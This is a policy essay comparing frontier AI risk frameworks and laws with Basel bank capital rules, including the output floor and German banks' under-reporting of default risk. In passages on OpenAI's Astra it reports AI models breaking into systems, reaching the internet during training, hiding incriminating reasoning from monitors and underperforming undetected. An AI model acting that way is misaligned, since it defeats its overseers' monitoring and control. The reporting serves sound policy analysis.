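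OpenAI's framework does not define a Critical safeguard, so the text can support either view of whether OpenAI kept to its own rule. The framework requires a halt only until the company has specified Critical safeguards, and OpenAI had specified a set of controls by the time it made its formal finding. It reports that these controls caused great cost and delay. But the framework also requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Instead, it continued some work on a model that it thought might be Critical, wrote the controls as it went, and judged for itself when they were good enough.

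The evidence for this finding was unusually strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that escaped a browser's protections when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

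A developer can confirm that a model is able to attack software by having it produce a working attack, which is how OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a definite answer in 25 days. Nobody can run the equivalent test in biology, so a developer might have to say "cannot rule out" about one model after another for years.

Judging whether the new safeguards were adequate was harder than establishing that Astra was Critical. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and the chance to break into the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break in in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

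However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. The new monitoring relies partly on that reasoning. When testers told Astra to underperform without getting caught, it succeeded. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, partly because of evaluation awareness. A developer that applies safeguards as a precaution thus avoids having to estimate how dangerous the model is, but it must still estimate how well the safeguards work, which involves many of the same problems.

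OpenAI had designed its August controls so that one compromised workload or service would not be enough to open a route to the internet. Later in September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI says its monitoring caught the incident. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

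By November this had become a general rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that frontier models should train with no live internet access. This is effectively a fixed requirement, because it applies to every frontier model, nobody has to decide first how dangerous a particular model is, and an outsider with access to the data centre could check compliance.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of those industries. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.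 By November it required one safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before outside release. It had also held back a successor called GPT-6.1 Astra.

The 2025 framework specifies no safeguards for the Critical tiers in biology and self-improvement, just as it had none for cybersecurity. The same problem could easily arise next in self-improvement, where METR could not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. Precaution is also far more disruptive at this level. Treating Opus 4 as dangerous meant that Anthropic used some computing and blocked some questions, but treating a model as Critical before anyone has written the safeguards means stopping work on it. A company can easily say "we cannot rule it out" when it has the safeguards ready, but without them it will be tempted to find some reason to rule the danger out.

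### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause training if capabilities outran its safeguards and it could not control a model. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on publishing documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

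According to the reasoning Axios quotes, if one developer pauses to put safety measures in place while others carry on, it loses its position, and the public may be no safer because the leading model now comes from a company that took less care. This argument is serious and does not depend on whether anyone can measure danger, but poor measurement makes the problem worse. A company that promises to apply the next tier of safeguards whenever it can't rule out danger, and to pause if it can't provide them, could end up pausing without ever having evidence that its model was dangerous.

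OpenAI has a narrower exception, which applies if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but it must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI announced the change, and perhaps whether it is still more protective than the rival. It is much harder for them to check whether Anthropic has a "significant lead", because that depends on what competitors have not yet released.

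Critics had objected before version 3.0 that these policies were voluntary. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out in 2025 that the United States had no binding rules on frontier systems, so nothing held the companies to their plans. The newsletter Transformer headlined its February 2026 article "The end of voluntary pauses". That proved premature, since OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the following months, first after its agents had broken into another company and later after a model had reached the internet during training. Those pauses are stronger evidence that a company may stop after something goes wrong than that it would stop because a test was inconclusive.

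The argument about competitors also supports having a regulator write the schedule. If every developer in a market must meet the same requirements, complying won't cause any of them to lose ground to a local rival, though they could still lose ground to developers in other countries.

### Sparing an estimate or avoiding one

The case for precaution is strongest when tests cannot rule out danger and the safeguards are ready and add little burden. A careful study, such as the laboratory trial with novices, can take longer than a release schedule allows. A company that waits for the results before deciding on safeguards must either delay its model for months or release it without them, and applying them immediately avoids both.

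A sceptic would reply that a developer can use the label to avoid measuring its model's risk more precisely. "High" in biology covers everything from a model that gives a novice some real help to one just short of helping an expert develop a new pathogen. A company that treats all its models as High can look careful without finding out where in that range each one falls. Further tests might let it remove some safeguards, but they might also show that the model belongs in the tier above. If removing the safeguards would save little and moving up a tier would stop the project, the company has a reason not to run those tests.

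Anthropic committed to keep testing Opus 4, and OpenAI kept testing Astra until it reached the more burdensome conclusion. This is evidence against the suspicion that developers will stop testing once they apply safeguards, though two companies under close public attention may not be typical. A developer that trained a frontier-scale model without hiring testers would find it much easier to declare the model High, buy the standard filters and investigate no further. If the model were actually Critical, it would have far too little protection, and the developer would not know.

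Letting developers adopt a tier as a precaution is therefore safe only if someone also makes them show that their models don't belong in the tier above. So far the companies decide that for themselves, although outsiders are starting to see more of the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would get access to OpenAI's unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. The same week, California sued OpenAI over a series of incidents that the state's attorney general described as a loss of control. The evaluators will study whether models work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch them. Their work, as ITPro describes it, does not include deciding which tier a model belongs in.

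## What AI laws fix in advance and what they leave to the developer

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own tiers under policies they wrote themselves. Both companies must also obey frontier AI laws in the European Union and California, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. These laws fix which developers must have a safety policy, which dangers it must cover and when reports are due, but they mostly let the developer decide how dangerous its model is and what to do about it. The main exception is security, where the European rules come close to a fixed schedule of requirements.

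### The European presumption and how to contest it

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most heavily. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish for each model, *Article 51* presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, individual steps of arithmetic) has such capabilities.

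A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per training token. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore use 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. A provider (the Act's word for the company that puts a model on the market) can do this calculation before training starts. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

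The provider may argue in its notification that its model is an exception. In guidelines on these duties, the European Commission (2025) explains how it will treat such arguments:

- The provider has to supply the evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results.
- The evidence should show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. Safeguards don't count, because a well-guarded model still poses risks that someone has to keep assessing.
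- The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.
- If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

This works as a fallback for a developer that cannot assess its model, because a developer with no evidence stays in the stricter class. To leave that class, it has to show only that its model is well behind the leading ones, and doesn't have to estimate the chance of an outbreak. That is easier than most questions in this field, and ordinary benchmarks are often enough to answer it.

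The presumption isn't enough on its own, because a provider in the stricter class must assess and mitigate its model's systemic risks. The company in the example, which trained a frontier-scale model without hiring testers, would easily cross the threshold and then be required to do an assessment it can't do.

### What the Code of Practice settles

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out that assessment. The details are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the chapter, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Companies that decline to sign, such as Meta, must show that they comply with the Act by other adequate means, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff.

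| Subject | What the chapter fixes | What the signatory decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Which further systemic risks its model poses |
| Testing | State-of-the-art methods; elicitation as good as the relevant attackers could manage; outside evaluators, with exceptions | Which tests to run and what the results mean |
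| Acceptable risk | Measurable tiers based on capability, at least one of which the model has not reached; a safety margin | Where the tiers begin, how wide the margin is, and whether the risk is acceptable |
| Security | A minimum class of attacker to defend against; a list of measures | Substitutes that achieve the same objective; how to phase the measures in |
| Safeguards on use | That they be appropriate and hold up under attack | Which ones to use |
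| Reporting | Deadlines and contents | The argument that the risk is acceptable |

Every signatory must assess the four risks in the first row, whatever its early tests suggest. It can't skip biological risk just because nobody on its staff has examined it. For each risk, it must write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate need not contain numbers, so a signatory may rate a risk as "moderate". Two developers can use that word for risks that differ a hundredfold.

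The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has written and justified itself. Its safety margin has to allow for weak elicitation, safeguards that attackers get around, and abilities the model may gain later. In principle, a developer with poor tests should therefore leave a wider margin. The chapter doesn't specify how wide, so each developer has to set its own margin, even if it knows little about its tests' failings.

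A signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Read strictly, this rule stops the company in the example, which has no basis for such a determination, and so is harsher than a fixed schedule would be. But the company makes the determination itself, and might find the risks acceptable based on a few public benchmarks. That would breach the duty to use state-of-the-art methods, but the Commission would have to detect the breach before it could act.

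### A security list that needs no risk estimate

For security, by contrast, the chapter requires a signatory to name the attackers it will keep out, and these must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines such a threat as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with substantial attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Insiders include the model itself, which might try to copy its own weights elsewhere.

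An appendix then lists measures the developer must take, such as keeping a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypting the weights with at least 256-bit security, rechecking at least every six months who and what may access them, and running background checks on staff who could gain access. The developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

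The company in the example could comply with most of this without knowing any virology. It would hire security engineers to work through the list, and an inspector could check the results. A capability test is still relevant in two places. A signatory must consider the model's current and expected capabilities when it names the attackers it must defend against, so a very capable model may need protection from stronger attackers. A model is also exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

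The chapter has no comparable list of safeguards on use. It gives filters, refusal training and staged release as examples, and requires only that the chosen measures be appropriate. The difference arises because the same security measures protect any model's weights, whereas filters have to target the particular harm that a model could help with. But the developer has to assess all four listed risks, so the chapter could have set a minimum filter for each.

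### Deadlines

The chapter also sets many deadlines. A signatory must have its safety framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before it releases the model. It must submit a report on the model by the day of release, though the Commission's AI Office may let a company acting in good faith send an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

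Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. The company has two days if its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors poorly can report later without missing the deadline.

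The chapter suggests testing for at least 20 business days for most risks and advertising for outside evaluators for 20 business days. The company in the example wanted to start selling in a month. If it advertised before testing, the two steps would take at least eight weeks, not counting the time needed to act on the results.

### A lighter route, and a missing fallback

A signatory can avoid some of this work by showing that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must be one that was on the market before the Code appeared in 2025 or that has been through the full assessment, and the signatory must have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies, for a given risk, if it meets three conditions:

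1. The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause that harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, apart from minor increases that don't matter to the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluators. If it qualifies on every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates.

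This replaces an estimate of risk with a comparison between two models, which many more developers could manage. But poor elicitation or sandbagging would lower the new model's scores and could make a dangerous model look safe. The developer also needs to know the reference model thoroughly. A company usually knows its own earlier models that well, but it knows another developer's only if it has the weights and everything else needed for a full assessment. A newcomer releasing its first model at the leaders' scale would probably have nothing to compare it with.

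Ordinarily, a signatory must bring in qualified outside evaluators. If it searches early and finds none, it may go ahead without them, but it must take the "potential additional uncertainty" into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The drafters foresaw this case and could have attached fixed safeguards to it, such as a bar on publishing the weights. Instead, the developer chooses how much to adjust its own judgement. Small companies can ask the AI Office for help in finding evaluators, but this helps only if the office knows of any who are available.

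### Enforcement in Europe

Signatories have been expected to comply since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A panel of 60 independent experts will support the AI Office (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

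The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some questions concerned security and the use of outside evaluators. According to Mondaq, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

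On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had been filing incident reports but the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. She also said the Commission always starts with information requests and could then open a formal investigation.

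In an open letter, three civil society groups object that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including the ones about compute (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Fixed schedules also rely on self-declaration if the regulator never checks developers' compute figures.

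The Commission may also have too many providers to check. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or make it quick to contest. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, and the consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original figure. If the threshold covers many ordinary models, exception requests become routine, and each one takes up staff who could be examining the leading providers.

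### State laws that hold developers to their own words

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. Developers whose gross revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year count as "large" and have more duties. The main one is to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess catastrophic risk, work with third parties and protect their models' weights.

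The law requires the framework to cover biological and similar weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, AI systems that commit crimes such as murder or theft on their own, and systems that escape their developers' control. It leaves the substance to the developer. Kodama and Chen point out that the framework is still binding, because a large developer that breaks it faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic or OpenAI could once drop a promise without legal consequences, but in California that promise is now enforceable while it remains in the published framework.

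That is a gain, but it gives developers more reason to word their frameworks cautiously than to develop models cautiously. Suppose one company promises that two named officers will approve every access to its weights, and another promises "appropriate access controls". If both let a contractor in unsupervised, the first has clearly broken its framework, while the second can argue that it hasn't. A developer is therefore more exposed to fines the more its framework resembles a fixed schedule of requirements.

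Other parts of SB 53 are fixed. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Normally every quarter, large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

For the company in the example, the revenue test matters more than any of this. It hasn't sold anything yet, so unless it earns enough from another business, it isn't a large developer. It must report incidents and respect whistleblower protections, but it doesn't have to publish a framework. It could release a frontier-scale model in California without writing down how it would recognise a dangerous one. If its revenue passed the threshold, it would have to publish a framework from the following year, though a document with little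 detail could satisfy that duty. The threshold spares small firms a burden, but revenue has no obvious connection to what a model can do.

Kodama and Chen note that New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Illinois has a similar bill, SB 315. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts three states with such statutes. ARI considers these statutes necessary first steps but objects that they don't guarantee that a framework is adequate.

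State enforcement has so far followed incidents, as with California's suit against OpenAI. Virkkunen said in November 2026 that several American states were investigating. A state can sue after an incident without anyone having estimated the risk beforehand, but for the same reason a suit does little to help a developer decide what to do before release.

### Having somebody else run the tests

If a developer can't assess its model, perhaps a public body could do it. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed giving the job to a standards body. The EU's AI Office can evaluate models under its new powers.

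A public tester has no product to sell, and it could run tests when a developer has run none. But METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that outside testers will sometimes fail too, so a law that relies on them needs a provision for cases where they report that they can't estimate a model's risk.

The other difficulty is having enough staff to test the models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers each release three models a year, that each model needs testing for five kinds of risk, and that each test takes four people the 20 business days that the European chapter suggests. That comes to 12,000 working days a year, or about 55 full-time staff. If the law covered 200 models a year, testing them would take more than 360. The chapter's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff for all its work. They cited the British institute as an example of how to recruit,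 since it pays far more than a government normally would and approaches candidates directly, and they noted that it managed this without having any rules to enforce.

ARI thinks a government can keep enough expertise to examine frontier models well but probably can't examine every developer continuously as their number grows. Private testers could do some of this work, but ARI sees no healthy market for them yet and isn't sure one will appear. It would therefore start with government examiners alone and add accredited firms only in areas where enough of them exist. ARI would keep those firms independent by having developers pay the firms' fees into a fund run by the regulator and by capping the share of revenue a firm could earn from any one developer.

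### Proposals for a federal minimum

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. ARI accepts that developers have the deepest expertise and should contribute to standards, but it wants the government to write them. ARI's blueprint would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Spending is a better test than revenue for the company in the example, because it has presumably spent that much and earned nothing.

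Each covered developer would publish a framework, as under the state laws, but a regulator would set minimum standards for its contents and raise them over time. Government examiners would check whether the developer follows the framework and whether the framework is good enough. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a developer's work immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

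These standards would still depend on evaluations. ARI wants them based on what models can do and how developers behave, with thresholds that refer to "model behavior or evaluation results". The company in the example would fail the examination, and the examiners would then have to test the model themselves. If the examiners and the company disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI proposes halting further development or deployment until they settled the dispute. This protects the public and provides a clear default, which the Code of Practice lacks. A developer would reasonably complain that the proposal sets no deadline and doesn't specify what the company must build to resume work.

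The blueprint would also let the regulator relax a technical requirement as safety science improves, but only if the public's safety margin doesn't shrink. This guards against the kind of retreat that companies have made from their own promises, but it also makes mistakes hard to correct. To loosen a requirement that was too strict, the regulator would have to show that the margin wouldn't shrink, and someone would have to estimate the risk to do so. The earlier objection that regulators don't yet know which specific measures work is stronger when the rules are this hard to loosen. ARI partly addresses this by having the whole scheme expire after nine years unless Congress renews it.

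Developers with customers nationwide also object that ARI would let states keep stricter rules. Meeting the federal standard would excuse a company only from state requirements that were equivalent or weaker. ARI replies that a federal law should be a minimum. ARI also would not give compliant companies immunity from lawsuits.

Even without these proposals, developers may face federal control. ARI claims that the Trump administration is already regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, American developers face requirements that are neither fixed in advance nor tied to published tests, and a developer with excellent evidence can't know whether it is enough. Congress was weighing several measures when ARI wrote. In November the Democrats won both chambers, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys in a *Financial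 Times* report that Uuk summarises. Trump remains in office, so any new law would need his signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

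## Bank loans: fixed risk weights and banks' own ratings

Bank regulation has a fallback that the AI laws lack. A bank without permission to use its own risk estimates must use the regulator's fixed figures. For almost forty years, regulators have been changing when banks may use their own estimates and when they must use the fixed figures.

Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that it doesn't have to repay, mostly shareholders' money and past profits. If a bank lends out 100, with 92 from depositors and 8 from shareholders, it can lose up to 8 and still repay its depositors in full. Regulators set a minimum because shareholders usually prefer less capital, which makes the same profit a higher return on their money, and because deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue shift part of the cost of failure onto other people.

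In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that agrees standards for its members to put into law, made that minimum depend on risk. Its agreement, Basel I, sorted a bank's assets into classes with weights of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%. The bank multiplied each asset by its weight and held capital equal to at least 8% of the total, called its risk-weighted assets. A $100 loan to a company had a weight of 100% and so required $8 of capital, while a $100 home mortgage had a weight of 50% and required $4. A supervisor could check the calculation by looking at who had borrowed and how much.

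Almost every company fell into the same class, however risky it was. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes the criticism that this rewarded banks for choosing riskier loans, which earned more interest but required no more capital than safer loans in the same class. Basel II, which the Committee agreed in 2004 and Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to fix this. It kept fixed weights as the "standardised approach" but let a bank use an internal model, its own method of rating borrowers, if its supervisor gave permission.

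### What a bank must show first

Under Basel II, a bank that wants to use its own ratings has to satisfy its supervisor on four main points:

- **Use.** German banks had to show that they had used a model internally for at least three years and that it was suitable for managing credit risk.
- **Data.** The bank needs at least five years of data to estimate how often borrowers default.
- **Validation.** It must test the model every year and adjust it if the estimates don't fit the defaults that occurred.
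- **Margins.** It must add a margin of caution to its estimates, and a larger one where its data or methods are weaker.

The first condition should discourage a bank from keeping a model that understates risk just for its supervisor, since the bank would lose money by lending on inaccurate ratings. The last condition resembles the safety margin in Europe's AI Code of Practice, but a bank supervisor examines the estimate before the bank may use it.

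That examination takes a lot of staff. Behn and colleagues note that many banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters between them. German supervisors could not review them all at once, so some portfolios stayed on fixed weights in the meantime.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, explains that a bank may also get permission to estimate only some of the inputs itself, and must then use the supervisor's figures for the others. In the simpler version of the internal-ratings approach, for example, the bank estimates how likely a borrower is to default, and the supervisor supplies the share of the loan that the bank would lose in a default.

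The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* has a separate fallback, called slotting, for loans that finance a single large project, such as a power plant. A bank that can't meet the standard for estimating default compares the project with written descriptions and places it in one of four grades, from strong to weak, each with a fixed risk weight. A strong project, for instance, has few competitors or a lasting advantage and can meet its obligations even in a severe downturn. The bank still has to use judgement to choose a grade, but it doesn't have to estimate a probability of default.

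### From a default probability to capital

A bank expects some borrowers to default every year, and it covers those losses through the interest it charges and the provisions it sets aside. Capital is for unusually bad years. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains that the formula aims for enough capital to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand:

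K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × maturity factor

K is the capital a bank must hold for each unit of lending. PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, and LGD (loss given default) is the share of the loan the bank then loses. R measures how closely borrowers' finances follow the economy. N converts a point on the standard bell curve into the probability of falling below it, and G does the reverse.

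The formula converts the default rate in an ordinary year into the rate in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. It multiplies this by the share of a loan lost in a default, subtracts the loss the bank already expects, and increases the result for longer loans, because their borrowers have more time to run into financial difficulty.

For example, a bank has loans of 100 to unrated firms, which have no grade from a credit rating agency. The firms have a 0.25% probability of default, the bank loses 45% of the amount owed when one defaults, and the loans run for two and a half years.

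1. For large firms with this default probability, the Committee's formula for R gives about 0.226.
2. The default rate in the very bad year comes to about 6.4%, roughly 26 times the ordinary rate.
3. The bank loses 45% of those loans, or 2.89.
4. Subtracting the expected loss of 0.11 (0.25% × 45% of 100) leaves about 2.77.
5. The maturity factor is about 1.43, which brings the capital requirement to 3.96.
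6. Multiplying by 12.5, the inverse of 8%, turns this into risk-weighted assets of about 49.5.

The Committee's own table, *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), gives the same result, a weight of 49.47%.

The bank supplies this model with the default probability and, if it has fuller permission, the loss given default. The regulator fixes everything else. The Committee set the confidence level as high as 99.9% partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates. A frontier AI developer usually has far more freedom in how it estimates risk.

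Under the standardised approach, the same loans have a weight of 100%, and the output floor lies between the two results. The floor limits how far internal models can lower a bank's requirement. Once countries have phased it in fully, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. If these loans were the bank's whole portfolio, it would need:

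| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Own ratings, no floor | 49.5 | 3.96 |
| Own ratings with the output floor | 72.5 | 5.80 |
| Standardised approach | 100 | 8.00 |

The gap is sometimes narrower. The Basel Committee (2025) gives smaller unrated firms a weight of 85% and rated firms between 20% and 150%. In countries that don't let banks use agency ratings, a sound company with securities on a recognised exchange can get 65%. For loans at that weight, the floor would be about 47, so the bank would use its own figure of 49.5.

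### What the floor can and cannot do

The BIS text of Basel II, an earlier set of rules, already contained temporary floors. For banks with the fullest permission, the floor fell from 90% of the Basel I requirement to 80% a year later. According to *Basel III finally finalized*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the 2017 reforms replaced these floors with the new output floor.

According to *Output floor* (2017), the floor is meant to reduce excessive variation between banks and make their capital ratios easier to compare. It also limits the damage from a bad model, even if no one finds the fault. The bank in the example can't get below 5.80, however low a default probability it reports.

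A bank with a mixed portfolio can still keep the whole reduction on some of its loans, because the floor applies to the total. If our bank also has 100 of other company loans under the standardised approach, its risk-weighted assets come to 149.5. That is above the floor of 145, so the bank holds only 3.96 of capital against the loans it rated itself.

When the floor does bind, the capital requirement again depends only on the fixed weights, so it doesn't fall when the bank replaces a loan to a risky company with an equal loan to a safe one in the same class. And if the regulator has set a weight in the standardised approach far too low, the floor is also too low, because it counts only 72.5% of that weight.

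### What German banks reported

Behn and colleagues used the slow changeover in Germany to test whether banks estimated risk honestly. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted internal ratings, one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved the models. From 2008 to 2012, these banks' capital requirements therefore depended on their own estimates for some loans but not others. The banks reported default probabilities for both groups of loans.

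Many firms had borrowed from two of these banks, one that had moved the relevant portfolio to internal ratings and one that had not. Both banks estimated the chance that the same firm would default within a year, so their estimates should have been close. Behn and colleagues found that the estimate was 22 to 29% lower when it determined the bank's capital requirement. For a typical borrower, this reduced the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

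The averages for all company loans at the 45 banks show the same pattern:

| | Loans under internal ratings | Loans still on fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reported default probability | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the five years | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Loss rate | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans with lower risk weights defaulted more often. An earlier working paper by the same three economists estimated that predicted default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low and reported higher loss rates on these loans. The revised version, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, relies more on comparing estimates for the same firm. It also makes a weaker claim about losses, describing them as similar or higher, and the averages in the table are nearly equal.

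The surprise of the financial crisis does not seem to explain this, because the same banks' estimates for loans on fixed weights were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The banks also charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The "use" condition was supposed to keep a bank's lending decisions in line with its reported ratings, but here the two seem to have diverged.

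Banks with less spare capital reported lower default probabilities, as did banks whose business was mainly lending. Under-reporting was worst for the safest-looking firms, where a small change in the reported probability reduces required capital the most. In the Committee's table, reporting 0.10% instead of 0.25% lowers the weight from 49.47% to 29.65%, so our bank would need 2.37 of capital instead of 3.96. A supervisor would have trouble catching this, because a year without defaults is likely at either probability. With 200 such borrowers, the bank would see no defaults in about 61% of years if the true probability were 0.25%, and in about 82% if it were 0.10%.

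When a portfolio moved to internal ratings, banks did not lower their risk estimates for the firms already in it, but they underestimated risk more in loans they made after the reform. Behn and colleagues do not claim that this was fraud. They compare it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A loan officer could, for instance, leave out an unfavourable impression of a company's managers without entering any false numbers.

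Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement on the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Supervisors had examined and approved the models, and banks had to check them against real defaults every year. The study covers one country and five unusual years, though they cite three other studies that confirm the finding in different settings.

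The under-reporting was greater where banks were allowed to estimate more of the inputs. It seemed weaker for the very few firms with an agency rating, perhaps because a supervisor could compare the bank's figure with an outside one.

### The same borrowers, different answers

The Basel Committee had found a related problem in 2013, when it compared how 32 large international banks rated the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. The Committee calculated that the choice of estimates could move a 10% capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction. A bank with a 10% ratio has $10 of capital for every $100 of risk-weighted assets. With another bank's estimates, the risk-weighted value of the same loans might be about $83, for a ratio of 12%, or $125, for a ratio of 8%.

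Most of the banks were within one percentage point. In a wider group of more than 100 banks, the Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights to differences in what the banks owned, and the rest to the practices of banks and their supervisors.

Behn and colleagues similarly found that the models used to set capital requirements were better than the others at separating firms that would default from firms that wouldn't, although their estimates were too low overall. Ranking borrowers correctly is enough for choosing between two of them, but setting a capital requirement takes an accurate estimate of the level of risk. Capability tests of AI models may have the same limit.

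According to the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017), many people had lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios by the height of the financial crisis. Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* (2018) quotes the Committee's complaint that unwarranted variation makes the ratios hard to compare. The 2017 reforms therefore added the output floor and restricted banks' models. For example, a bank may no longer assume a default probability below 0.05% for a company, or use its own estimate of loss given default for loans to large companies.

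### Why operational-risk models went altogether

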